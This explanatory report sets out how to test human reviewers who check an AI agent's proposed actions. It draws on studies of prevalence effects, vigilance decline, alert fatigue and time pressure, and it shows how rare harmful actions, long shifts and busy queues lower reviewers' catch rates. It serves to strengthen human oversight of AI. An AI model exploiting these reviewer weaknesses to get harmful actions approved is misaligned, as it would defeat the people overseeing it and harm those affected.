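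Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts judged the images first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. Without AI, their estimates were off by an average of 13.55 percentage points with no countdown and 15.29 with one. The difference was only just significant in a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in one direction, and time pressure had no significant effect in the analysis of all four conditions together.

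The experts abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 19 of 280 cases (about 7%) both with and without the countdown. However, their final estimates moved further towards the AI's under time pressure, and when wrong advice changed their minds, their average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Each average comes from 19 cases. Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in a clinic usually comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown, so the experiment may not show how pathologists behave on a busy day.

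Hospital records come closer to that. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, studied 8,338 emergency reports that junior radiologists wrote at a Shanghai hospital. Senior radiologists checked every report, and the study counted the corrections that could have affected a patient's care.

| Part of shift | Reports per hour | Share corrected |
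|---|---|---|
| Early day (8:00–10:59) | 30.3 | 28.9% |
| Late day (11:00–15:59) | 23.6 | 22.2% |
| Early night (20:00–1:59) | 30.1 | 22.9% |
| Late night (2:00–7:59) | 10.3 | 19.0% |

Workload can explain at most part of the difference in correction rates. On both shifts, the busier half had more corrections, as expected under time pressure. But early day and early night were equally busy, and their correction rates differed by 6 points. At night, the workload fell by two-thirds between the halves, but the correction rate fell by only 4 points. By day, the workload fell much less, but the correction rate fell by nearly 7 points. The cases may have differed between periods, and the senior radiologists were under the same pressure, which could have changed how many mistakes they found.

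When reviewers have too little time, they have to choose what to skip. Faas and colleagues gave participants a marking task with less than 15 seconds for each student answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as looking for the AI's typical weaknesses, concentrating on borderline marks, or picking the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Reviewers who check the enjoyable cases first could leave the riskiest ones unread.

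### What alert volume does to accuracy

When there are many clinical alerts, people can give little time to each one. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system whose software interrupted hospital staff 53,106 times a month, taking about 71 hours of their time in total, or under 5 seconds per alert. It also cites research in which clinicians ignored up to 96% of alerts.

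Volume can mean the total number of alerts or the number that arrive together, and the two may have different effects. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed over a million reminders that 112 primary care clinicians received in and around New York. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They were 10% less likely to accept one for every 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier reminder about the same patient. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference.

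That last result does not show that a heavy workload is harmless. A clinician with twice as many visits may have worked twice as many days, so the annual number of visits is a weak measure of time pressure. The study also counted how many reminders clinicians accepted, and they may have been right to dismiss some of the others.

Other hospital research mostly reports harm. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. In some hospitals nurses ignored alarms or switched them off. The timing of alerts matters as well as their number. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something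 else. Participants in a test of alerts usually have no other task, so they have less reason to dismiss one.

In cyber operations, extra false alarms may slow analysts down before they cause them to miss attacks. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, 51 volunteers each reviewed 50 alerts, of which either 50% or 86% were false. The group with more false alarms took 21.4 seconds per alert, compared with 15.6 for the other group. The median share of their escalations that were correct was 33%, compared with 80%. The two groups' catch rates did not differ significantly, but even the slowest participant finished in 31 minutes of a session that lasted about an hour. Analysts with a fixed shift and a full queue would not have had the extra time and might have missed attacks instead.

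These results don't show how to convert minutes per case into a catch rate, so the desk has to measure that relationship itself. It could give reviewers comparable sets of cases at an average of 3 minutes, 1.5 minutes and 56 seconds per case. The cases should arrive in a queue that follows the recorded pattern, so that reviewers can spend longer on a doubtful case and hurry through the next three. A countdown on each case would prevent this.

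### Disputed review time in the Iran war

Reports on the 2026 war in Iran illustrate how hard it is to judge reviewers' working conditions afterwards if nobody recorded them. In the first 24 hours, the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. One strike that day hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other reports give different totals. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' time for reviewing targets is "exceedingly small".

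People involved in the Pentagon's investigation gave Bloomberg a similar account, which Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* summarises. They said the decision to launch such a large attack limited the time for finalising targets and increased the risk of errors, and that US Central Command, which ran the operation, had relied too much on systems such as Maven.

The former military officials interviewed in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) placed the main failure much earlier. The site had once been part of a military compound, and they thought it was probably on a target list that US forces had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but unless they compared current satellite images with older ones, they would have had little reason to doubt that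 it was military. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

If that account is right, the information on the reviewers' screens mattered more than the time they had, and more time with the same outdated record might have changed nothing. The reviewers could also have had both outdated information and too little time. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack. His statement covers the reviewers' power to stop a strike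 but not how long they had to consider one.

The number of strikes cannot settle the dispute, because the time spent on each target depends on how many people reviewed the targets, when they started and how much checking they had done before the war. The public reports do not give those figures. Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets would assume that one person reviewed them all in sequence on the day of the attack. In March, more than 120 members of the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the school as a target (Military Times, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

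## Choosing how many bad cases the test contains

At the invented desk, one action in 200 is harmful. A test that copied this rate would need thousands of reviews to give a useful estimate of how many bad cases reviewers miss, so most test designers include far more bad cases than the job does. This saves time, but it also changes how people behave, because people miss a larger share of bad cases when those cases are rarer. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

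### Evidence for the prevalence effect

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% of the images did. Each image stayed on the screen until the volunteer answered, so a time limit did not cause the misses. Including common targets evidently did not keep volunteers alert to rare ones. When the test mixed several kinds of target, they missed 11% of the kind that appeared in 44% of images, 25% of the kind that appeared in 10%, and 52% of the kind that appeared in 1%.

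The same thing happens with much rarer items in a smartphone game where players search bags for forbidden objects. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. At the desk, if one harmful action in 20 is a fraudulent change to a supplier's bank details, such changes make up 0.025% of all actions. Reviewers might miss most of them even if their overall catch rate looks good.

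Trained staff also miss more threats when threats are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found this in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, which tested 125 new officers on five blocks of baggage images. Threats appeared in half the bags in one block and in at most 5% in the others. The officers received feedback on their answers only in the 50% block.

The most relevant study for a test designer is *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), which added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 participating radiologists read the same 100 cases in a single session of about three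 hours.

| | In the clinic (about 1% cancers) | In the laboratory (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |

In the clinic, radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The difference in false alarms between the clinic and the laboratory was not statistically significant. Besides the difference in prevalence, the laboratory readers knew that they were in a study and that no patient would be affected. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, if anything. But it could also have made them more willing to mark a case for recall, so prevalence may not explain all of the 18-point gap in miss rates.

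Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications between people's performance when targets appeared in 1% to 30% of cases and when they appeared in around 50%. At the lower rates, people's thresholds for reporting a target were higher by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change significantly. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably in either respect.

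The figure of 1.8 may be too high. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals publish mainly striking results, although Caruso and colleagues think differences between the studies are a more likely reason. They also left out more than half of about 140 eligible comparisons because data were missing.

### Studies of experts that found no effect

Some studies of radiologists found that prevalence made no difference to performance. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, 22 experienced radiologists looked for lung lesions in 30 chest images, 15 of them abnormal. Before each viewing, the researchers told some of them to expect 9, 15 or 22 abnormal images and told the others nothing. The radiologists' eye movements increased when they expected more abnormal images, but their performance did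 not change significantly. According to Health Imaging's *Radiology*, the researchers suggested that studies could therefore use whatever mix of cases gives the most statistical power for the readers' effort.

That conclusion is safe only for some purposes. The researchers measured performance with a curve of catch rate against false-alarm rate, which shows how well a reader tells abnormal images from normal ones but not where the reader sets the threshold. The actual share of abnormal images was also 50% throughout, so the radiologists could see that a forecast of 9 was too low.

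The choice of measure can conceal the effect of prevalence. An earlier laboratory study with 14 readers found no change in the area under the curve as prevalence changed. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) re-analysed the data in *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* and found that the readers' confidence ratings had moved with prevalence in a way that fits a shift in threshold. *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016) reports that radiologists who expected more disease raised more false alarms in some clinical contexts.

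Feedback explains some of the other disagreements. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, had 25 novices and 21 laboratory professionals judge whether images showed a type of abnormal blood cell. The share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20% partway through. When people got feedback after each answer on whether they were right, both groups raised their thresholds for calling a cell abnormal, the professionals by less. Without feedback, neither group's threshold changed significantly. People who got feedback first kept a high threshold in the next part of the experiment, even though the feedback had stopped and half the cells were abnormal again.

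The radiologists in the hospital study missed more cancers in the clinic even without such feedback, probably because they already knew that cancer is rare in screening. A test designer should therefore avoid telling reviewers after each case whether they were right, unless they are told this on the job, and should give any practice round with feedback the same share of bad cases as the job. Experienced reviewers may then keep some of the threshold they use at work. In the blood cell study, the professionals who began without feedback were at first reluctant to call a cell abnormal.

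### Why a rational reviewer changes the threshold

Part of the prevalence effect is sensible behaviour. Suppose an ideal observer, an imaginary reviewer who makes the best possible use of the evidence, has a d′ of 2.5 and counts a missed harmful action and a wrong stop as equally bad. This reviewer should stop an action only when it is more likely to be harmful than not.

That depends on how suspicious the action looks and on how common harmful actions are. If half of all actions are harmful, the threshold belongs midway between the two bell curves. If one in 200 is harmful, the odds are 199 to 1 against before the reviewer has looked at anything. The evidence then has to favour harm by more than 199 to 1 to justify a stop. With p for the prevalence and ln for the natural logarithm, the best threshold is:

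c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

When 0.5% of cases are bad, the odds against a case being bad are 199 to 1. The natural log of 199 is 5.3, so the criterion c is about 2.1. The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F then follow from z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c.

| Prevalence | Best threshold (c) | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 89% | 11% |
| 10% | 0.88 | 64% | 1.7% |
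| 2% | 1.56 | 38% | 0.25% |
| 0.5% | 2.12 | 19% | 0.04% |

The reviewer is equally good at recognising harm in all four rows. On an ordinary day, a reviewer using the threshold in the bottom row would catch about one of the six harmful actions and make about five mistakes in 1,200 decisions. A reviewer using the threshold in the top row would catch five or six, but would also wrongly stop about 126 acceptable actions.

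A payments desk would not treat a miss and a wrong stop as equally bad. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the odds in the formula are divided by 20, c falls to 0.92, and the best catch rate at 0.5% prevalence is 63%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. If a miss is about 199 times as bad, the best threshold is back in the middle, where the catch rate is 89%. An organisation that wants that catch rate at this prevalence has in effect accepted that ratio, and it needs enough staff to deal with the wrong stops.

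People shift their thresholds much less than an ideal observer would. Calculated from the rates in the hospital study, the threshold c was about −0.3 in the laboratory and 0.2 in the clinic, a rise of less than half a point. An ideal observer who discriminated as well as the radiologists did in the laboratory would have shifted c by about 2.5 points. This comparison holds however bad the radiologists considered a miss, as long as they considered it equally bad in both places.

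The threshold is only part of the explanation. One leading theory, which Caruso and colleagues describe, adds a second threshold for how long people search before they give up. A reviewer who gives up sooner sees less of the evidence. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence, and they attribute most misses to drifting attention. If they are right, a test full of bad cases may also keep people more attentive than the job does. An organisation can't count on removing the effect before the test. In *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, Wolfe (2016) reports that most remedies his group tried in the laboratory did not work.

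### What each choice costs

Suppose the desk wants its test to include 100 harmful actions and gives reviewers the 1.5 minutes per action that they have at work.

| Share of harmful actions in the test | Reviews needed | Hours of reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 5 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 25 |
| 2% | 5,000 | 125 |
| 0.5% (as at work) | 20,000 | 500 |

If the test contained bad cases at their natural rate, all five reviewers would have to spend nearly 17 full working days on it. Wolfe points out that a radiologist might read thousands of cases in a year but not in an afternoon. Hospitals could not avoid the problem by raising the share of cancers in live screening to 10%, because the radiologists would notice at once.

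An enriched test, with many more bad cases than the job has, takes a few hours. It suits comparisons of discrimination, such as whether reviewers recognise harm better on one screen layout than on another. The catch rate it measures will usually be higher than the catch rate at work. A half-and-half mix also measures false alarms imprecisely. If reviewers wrongly stop 2 of 100 acceptable actions, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 7%. With 400 acceptable actions and 8 wrong stops, the range narrows to 1–4%, and the test of 500 actions still takes only 12.5 hours.

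Enrichment can also lead to the wrong decision about whether to add reviewers. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people labelled cases at several prevalence levels. Combining several people's judgments reduced both misses and false alarms in most conditions. But in one experiment at 10% prevalence, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and combining their judgments raised the miss rate. If three reviewers err independently, a majority vote misses about 10% of bad cases when each reviewer misses 20%, but about 65% when each misses 60%. A desk that tested majority voting on a set where half the cases were bad might therefore adopt it and then catch fewer bad cases at work.

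A less time-consuming way to keep bad cases rare is to show each person very few of them and recruit many people. A hundred people could each review 40 actions, with one harmful action near the end. That takes 4,000 reviews in total and one hour per person. Until the harmful action arrives, each person has seen only acceptable ones, as reviewers at the desk do for most of the day. Anthropic's test used this design, with 1,053 testers and one dangerous command per session. The result shows how well the group performs but almost nothing about any one person, who either caught the action or did not. A desk with only five reviewers would also find this test hard to run. They could repeat the session, but after the first harmful action they would be looking out for the next.

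The desk might settle on 2%, which needs a quarter as many cases as the natural rate of 0.5% to include the same number of bad ones. Researchers disagree on whether that is close enough to the natural rate. Caruso and colleagues found that thresholds shifted roughly linearly, by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point between the two rates. On that basis, going from 2% to 0.5% would add less than 0.1 to a shift that averages 1.8, and a test at 2% would lose almost no realism. Mitroff and Biggs found a logarithmic relationship in the game data. If that holds, each fourfold drop in prevalence does about the same harm, so going from 2% to 0.5% matters as much as going from 8% to 2%.

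The logarithmic relationship is the better guide for a desk like this one. Most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled used rates between 2% and 5%, with few below 1%, so their straight line is weak evidence about what happens at 0.5%. The ideal observer's threshold also follows a logarithm. The game players were not professionals, but their results cover this range. The same reasoning applies to the hospital study, where Evans and colleagues judged the rise from 0.3% to 1% too small to matter. If the rise did matter, radiologists normally miss more than 30% of such cancers.

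### How many bad cases are enough

The precision of a catch rate depends on the number of bad cases, however many acceptable ones surround them. With n bad cases and a catch rate of H, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √[H × (1 − H) ÷ n]

With 100 bad cases and a measured catch rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the true rate probably lies between 72% and 88%. With 25 bad cases, the margin is 16 points. Cutting the margin to 4 points takes 400 bad cases, which means 80,000 reviews if bad cases appear at their natural rate of 1 in 200. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a review design that catches 80% of bad cases and one that catches 70%, the test would need about 290 bad cases under each design.

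Even a reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 could have a true catch rate as low as 86%. The formula also holds only if every catch is a separate piece of evidence. If five reviewers all see the same 20 harmful actions, the test has 100 decisions but only 20 different actions, and an obvious one will add five catches. The margin is then wider than 8 points, so the desk would do better to give each reviewer different actions.

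### Using discrimination to estimate the catch rate at work

Because prevalence mostly moves the threshold, an organisation can measure discrimination in an enriched test and estimate the threshold from live work. Suppose the desk's reviewers catch 90% of harmful actions in such a test and wrongly stop 10% of acceptable ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.6. In the ten-day example, they stopped 281 of 12,000 actions at work, or 2.3%. Since only about 0.5% of actions are harmful, the false-alarm rate at work must be close to 2% whatever the catch rate is. A reviewer with a d′ of 2.6 and a false-alarm rate of 2% catches about 70% of harmful actions. This estimate is 20 points below the test result, and the desk can make it without labelling any live approvals.

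The hospital study provides a check on this method. The laboratory rates imply a d′ of about 1.8. With the clinic's false-alarm rate of 20%, that predicts that radiologists would catch 83% of the cancers inserted in the clinic, but they caught 70%. The clinic figure is based on 50 cancers and has a margin of error of about 13 points, so chance could explain much of the gap, as could shorter searches or wandering attention. The desk should treat its own 70% as a likely upper limit and check it with planted cases in live work.

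### Spotting a report that hides its prevalence

A vendor's report may state that reviewers caught 80% of harmful actions, wrongly stopped 5% of acceptable ones, and were correct in 94% of their stops, without giving the prevalence of harmful actions in the test. The reader can work it out from these figures. For every 100 harmful actions, reviewers stopped 80. If those 80 were 94% of all stops, there were about 5 wrong stops. Since reviewers wrongly stopped 5% of acceptable actions, there were about 100 acceptable actions for every 100 harmful ones, so half the actions in the test were harmful. At the desk's prevalence, only about 7% of the same reviewers' stops would be correct.

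Many reports omit the figures needed for this calculation. Some give a single accuracy percentage, which cannot be interpreted without the prevalence. Others give a large number of decisions, such as 5,000, but not the number of different bad cases or reviewers. A "balanced" set of cases usually means half good and half bad. The buyer should ask for four counts: bad cases stopped, bad cases approved, acceptable cases stopped and acceptable cases approved. Anyone who ran the test has these counts, and the buyer can use them to calculate the prevalence, both rates and the margin of error.

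## Choosing how long test sessions last and what else reviewers must do

Each reviewer at the invented desk reviews for about six hours a day, while most tests last an hour or less. A short test will overstate the catch rate if people detect fewer bad cases the longer they watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have argued for more than 60 years about how much of it occurs outside the laboratory.

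### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British airmen patrolling the Bay of Biscay searched radar screens for German submarines and missed more of them the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his clock test, a pointer moved round a blank dial one step a second, and volunteers had to report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or 1% of the pointer's movements.

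Volunteers watching the clock missed more jumps in the second half-hour than in the first, and did not recover during the rest of the two-hour session. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies book chapter, puts the decline at about 10% after 30 minutes. *Vigilance*, See's 2014 review for Sandia National Laboratories, reports that the decline is typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. A 30-minute break restored performance fully. So a one-hour test would reveal most of the decline, provided that reviewing AI is like watching the clock.

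### The dispute over real work

There are good reasons to doubt that it does. *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance* (Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone, 1977) describes E. Elliott's 1960 objection that close simulations of radar and sonar search had never produced the clock-test pattern. Performance sometimes declined slowly over a two-hour watch, but more often it did not decline at all. Other critics pointed out that a double jump lasts only a moment, whereas a warning on a working display usually stays until somebody deals with it.

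Thackray and colleagues tested this with 48 students, who watched a simulated air traffic display for two hours. Now and then an aircraft's altitude changed to an impossible value for up to a minute. The students missed only one of 1,920 such changes. Those with 4 or 8 aircraft on the screen did not slow down over the session, but those with 16 did, mainly because their slowest responses went from an average of 17 seconds in the first half-hour to 23 in the last.

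Defenders of vigilance research accept that the early tasks were too simple. See argues that more realistic studies have not departed significantly from the original findings, but the examples in that review give mixed support:

- Researchers inserted simulated aircraft tracks into the live picture that operators at NORAD, the North American air defence command, use to identify aircraft. Over all shifts together, time on watch had no effect. A decrement appeared on the midnight shift.
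- In a 90-minute test with video from diamond-processing plants, 23% of 42 camera operators lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60% in the second and 50% in the third. Losing concentration is not the same as missing an incident, although it makes a miss more likely.
- Thirty ship's officers kept four-hour watches in a simulator and had slower reactions at the end of each watch. The researchers measured this with a separate attention task, not by counting hazards that the officers overlooked.

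The NORAD result fits Elliott's account about as well as it fits See's, because most watches showed no decline. A scoping review, *The dangers of occupational vigilance*, reports that vigilance declines within 5 to 15 minutes across a range of jobs, but notes that the evidence relies heavily on laboratory simulations. Field studies are still awkward enough to run that *Vigilance Research Beyond the Laboratory* (2026), an article in *Human Factors*, offers practical guidance on running them.

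Reviewing an AI's proposed actions is like the clock test in that bad cases are rare. But each action stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, so a reviewer who looks away for ten seconds misses nothing. A tired reviewer is more likely to approve the action without reading it properly.

### Mammograms, baggage and radar

The largest field study, *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021), analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway's breast screening programme. It counted readings as one batch until the radiologist stopped for at least 15 minutes, and numbered each reading by its position in the batch. Two radiologists read every examination, and if only one of them flagged a cancer, the other's reading counted as a miss.

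In the raw figures, radiologists caught 93.2% of cancers in the first three positions and 83.7% after position 66. Much of that gap probably isn't due to tiredness. Backmann and colleagues suspect that radiologists sometimes read an examination first because staff had told them it was suspicious. They therefore left out the first three positions and adjusted for time of day, weekday and differences between radiologists. The last two columns below come from applying the earlier formulas to their estimates.

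| Position in batch | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.8 | 0.21 |
| 60 | 87.7% | 4.8% | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| 150 | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.8 | 0.46 |

True and false positives both fell as the batch went on. The radiologists stayed about as good at telling cancers from normal images, but they wanted more evidence before flagging an image. Their median reading time fell from 35 seconds at position 10 to 23 seconds at position 150, and this faster reading accounted for about a sixth of the fall in true positives. Part of the change may be due to the prevalence effect, which would be stronger if the radiologists read the suspicious examinations first, leaving fewer cancers in the rest of the batch.

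The true fall in the catch rate could be larger than these figures. The study could not count cancers that both radiologists missed. Both read in the same order under the standard procedure, so they may be more likely to miss the same cancer when it comes late in a long batch. The radiologists also had no set batch size, so those who felt tired may have stopped.

Airport screeners show a similar pattern over shorter periods. European rules limit them to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. According to Buser's thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023), this limit probably came from laboratory vigilance research. In a laboratory experiment for the thesis, 71 professional screeners inspected images for an hour, and some of them took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes. Neither group became worse at telling targets from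 non-targets, and the breaks had no effect on performance, though screeners without breaks reported more distress.

The screeners' thresholds for reporting a threat did change. From the first 20 minutes to the second, screeners became more reluctant to report a threat when one bag in eight contained one, and more willing when half the bags did. Their thresholds were stable after that. Buser had told them the share of threats beforehand, but they adjusted fully only after experiencing it.

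Buser then followed screeners at a European airport for four months. Software inserted images of fictional threats into the X-rays of real bags, and 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time in a room away from the checkpoint. As a session went on, they caught fewer of the fictional threats, but only when they were inspecting many images per minute. They also decided faster and sent fewer bags to be searched, whatever their pace. These screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions lasted 35 minutes on average, so the results may be too optimistic for people who have to keep going.

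Buser summarises two studies in which catches fell over time. Meuter and Lacherez found that the catch rate at an international airport fell by 2 points over sessions of up to 30 minutes, but only when screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute. In a laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues, catches and false alarms both fell between the first hour and the fourth, while discrimination stayed about the same.

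*Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1982) reports a study at the US Federal Aviation Administration in which 16 experienced controllers watched 16 simulated aircraft for two hours. The controllers missed 2 of 640 altitude errors and were faster than a comparison group of students. Both groups slowed down after about 90 minutes, which Thackray and Touchstone suggest may be the limit for steady attention on such a task. Each error stayed on the screen for up to a minute, so a controller whose attention lapsed could still catch it, unlike a reviewer who has already clicked "approve".

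### Session length and breaks

These studies suggest that reviewers' behaviour changes on at least two timescales. In the first 20 to 40 minutes, they learn how rare bad cases are and adjust their thresholds. Slower changes appear after 90 minutes, or over hundreds of cases.

A one-hour test can cover reviewers' early adjustment, show whether performance deteriorates sooner with a fast queue than with a slow one, and compare two screen layouts under the same conditions. The first 20 minutes are a poor guide to the rest because reviewers' thresholds are still settling. Testers should either begin with a warm-up at the same prevalence or report that period separately.

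A one-hour test cannot show what happens in the fifth hour of a shift. At 1.5 minutes per action, a reviewer at the desk handles only 40 actions in the first hour but 240 by the end of the day. It is unclear whether the Norwegian decline depends on the number of cases or the time spent, and a mammogram takes much less time than one of the desk's actions. The safest course is therefore for some test sessions to last a full shift.

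The test should copy the breaks that reviewers take in practice and leave out any that they skip on busy days. Breaks help much more in some jobs than in others. In a 1959 study by Colquhoun, described by See, factory inspectors worked at a pace set by a machine. Those who had a five-minute break after half an hour missed an average of 9.9 defects in the next half-hour, while those who worked straight through missed 44.1. In Buser's experiment, where breaks made no difference, screeners set their own pace. If this explains the contrast, a break will help most just before the desk's busy hour, when the queue sets the pace. Reviewers need not be idle during the break, since See concludes that switching to another task about every 30 minutes is enough.

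### Time of day, other duties and repeated sessions

Volunteers usually take tests during the day. Several studies in See's review found that people doing inspection or monitoring work performed worst at night, and the NORAD operators showed their decrement on the midnight shift. The evidence about daytime is less consistent: laboratory volunteers generally detect more signals in the afternoon or evening than in the morning, often with more false alarms, but earlier work by Backmann and colleagues found that breast radiologists' catch rate fell during the day and their specificity rose. An organisation should therefore test people at the hours they will work and not use daytime results to approve a night shift.

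Reviewers also have other tasks at work. In one version of Mackworth's test, volunteers had to listen for a telephone message while watching the clock, and they did worse overall even though only one message came. A test could include a constant second task to reproduce this demand, but that would leave out the effect of changes in workload. In an experiment described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who moved abruptly from a slow stream of events to a fast one detected considerably fewer signals than people who had watched the fast stream throughout. In another experiment, people who stopped doing a second monitoring task did worse immediately afterwards than people who had never had one.

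The desk's test should therefore include a quiet period followed by the 240 actions that arrive between ten and eleven. Reviewers should also have to answer colleagues' questions and write up stopped actions at the times these duties come up in records of the real job. Somebody should score these duties too. Otherwise, reviewers who know that the test is about harmful actions can neglect everything else and achieve a catch rate that they couldn't sustain at work.

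Repeating the sessions over several weeks shows whether the first results last. Over the four months of Buser's study, screeners caught more fictional threats, sent more bags to be searched and took longer over each image. Practice could explain this, but so could a change of season, because passengers pack different things at different times of year. Fatigue can also build up. In one study that the National Academies chapter describes, people who did monitoring tasks and data entry for three consecutive 12-hour days became drowsier and more strained over each day and from one day to the next.

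The desk's proposed test of 5,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, takes 125 hours, or about four shifts for each reviewer. Spreading the shifts over a month, with two on consecutive days, would be less convenient than holding them all in one week, but it would take the same number of hours and give some evidence about the effects of both practice and accumulated fatigue.

### Analysing results by position in the session

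Averaging a whole session hides any change within it, so the analysis should divide each session into periods. The cases must be equally hard from one period to the next. If every reviewer sees the same cases in the same order, a run of difficult ones in the last hour will look like fatigue. Buser divided the images into 12 blocks, varied their order between screeners and moved everyone to the next block every five minutes. The analysis counted only the first 24 images in each block, which everyone had time to finish, so fast and slow screeners were judged on the same images.

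The desk should record both the position of each case and the time since the reviewer's last break, because reviewers who speed up reach the same position sooner. It should also record the false-alarm rate for each period. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, argue for measures that describe performance more fully than detection rate alone, since a lower catch rate can have several causes. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, discusses three: a higher threshold, weaker discrimination, and no longer attending to the task. Each affects catches and false alarms differently. Researchers have disagreed about their relative importance since 1963.

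| What happens during the session | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold rises | Falls | Falls by a larger proportion |
| Discrimination weakens, threshold midway between the curves | Falls | Rises |
| Reviewers approve some cases unread | Falls | Falls by the same proportion |

In Norway, the catch rate fell by 7% of its starting value between positions 10 and 300, while the false-alarm rate fell by 38%. Unread cases cannot explain most of the drop in false alarms, but a higher threshold for flagging can. Telling reviewers to be stricter could correct a threshold that has drifted, but would do little for a reviewer who has stopped reading.

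Few organisations can measure a small decline in performance directly. To have an 80% chance of detecting the Norwegian fall from 88.6% to 85.9%, a test would need about 2,400 bad cases at each of the two positions. The desk's four shifts would provide about 50 harmful actions in the first halves of shifts and 50 in the second. With a catch rate near 70%, the difference between the halves would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so the test could detect only a severe decline.

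The false-alarm rate can be measured more precisely because acceptable actions are so common. With about 2,450 acceptable actions in each half and a false-alarm rate near 2%, the margin of error on the difference between halves is about 0.8 percentage points. If the false-alarm rate falls from 2% to 1% during the shift and discrimination stays at 2.6, the catch rate falls from 70% to about 60%. It falls further if discrimination also weakens.

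The desk can look for the same sign in live work, where most stops are false alarms. If reviewers stop a smaller share of actions as the shift goes on, this suggests that they are raising their threshold for stopping an action or no longer reading every case. A manager who doesn't know this might welcome the change, because the reviewers would also be getting faster. The desk has to compare similar actions, since the agents prepare payments in the morning and may do other work later.

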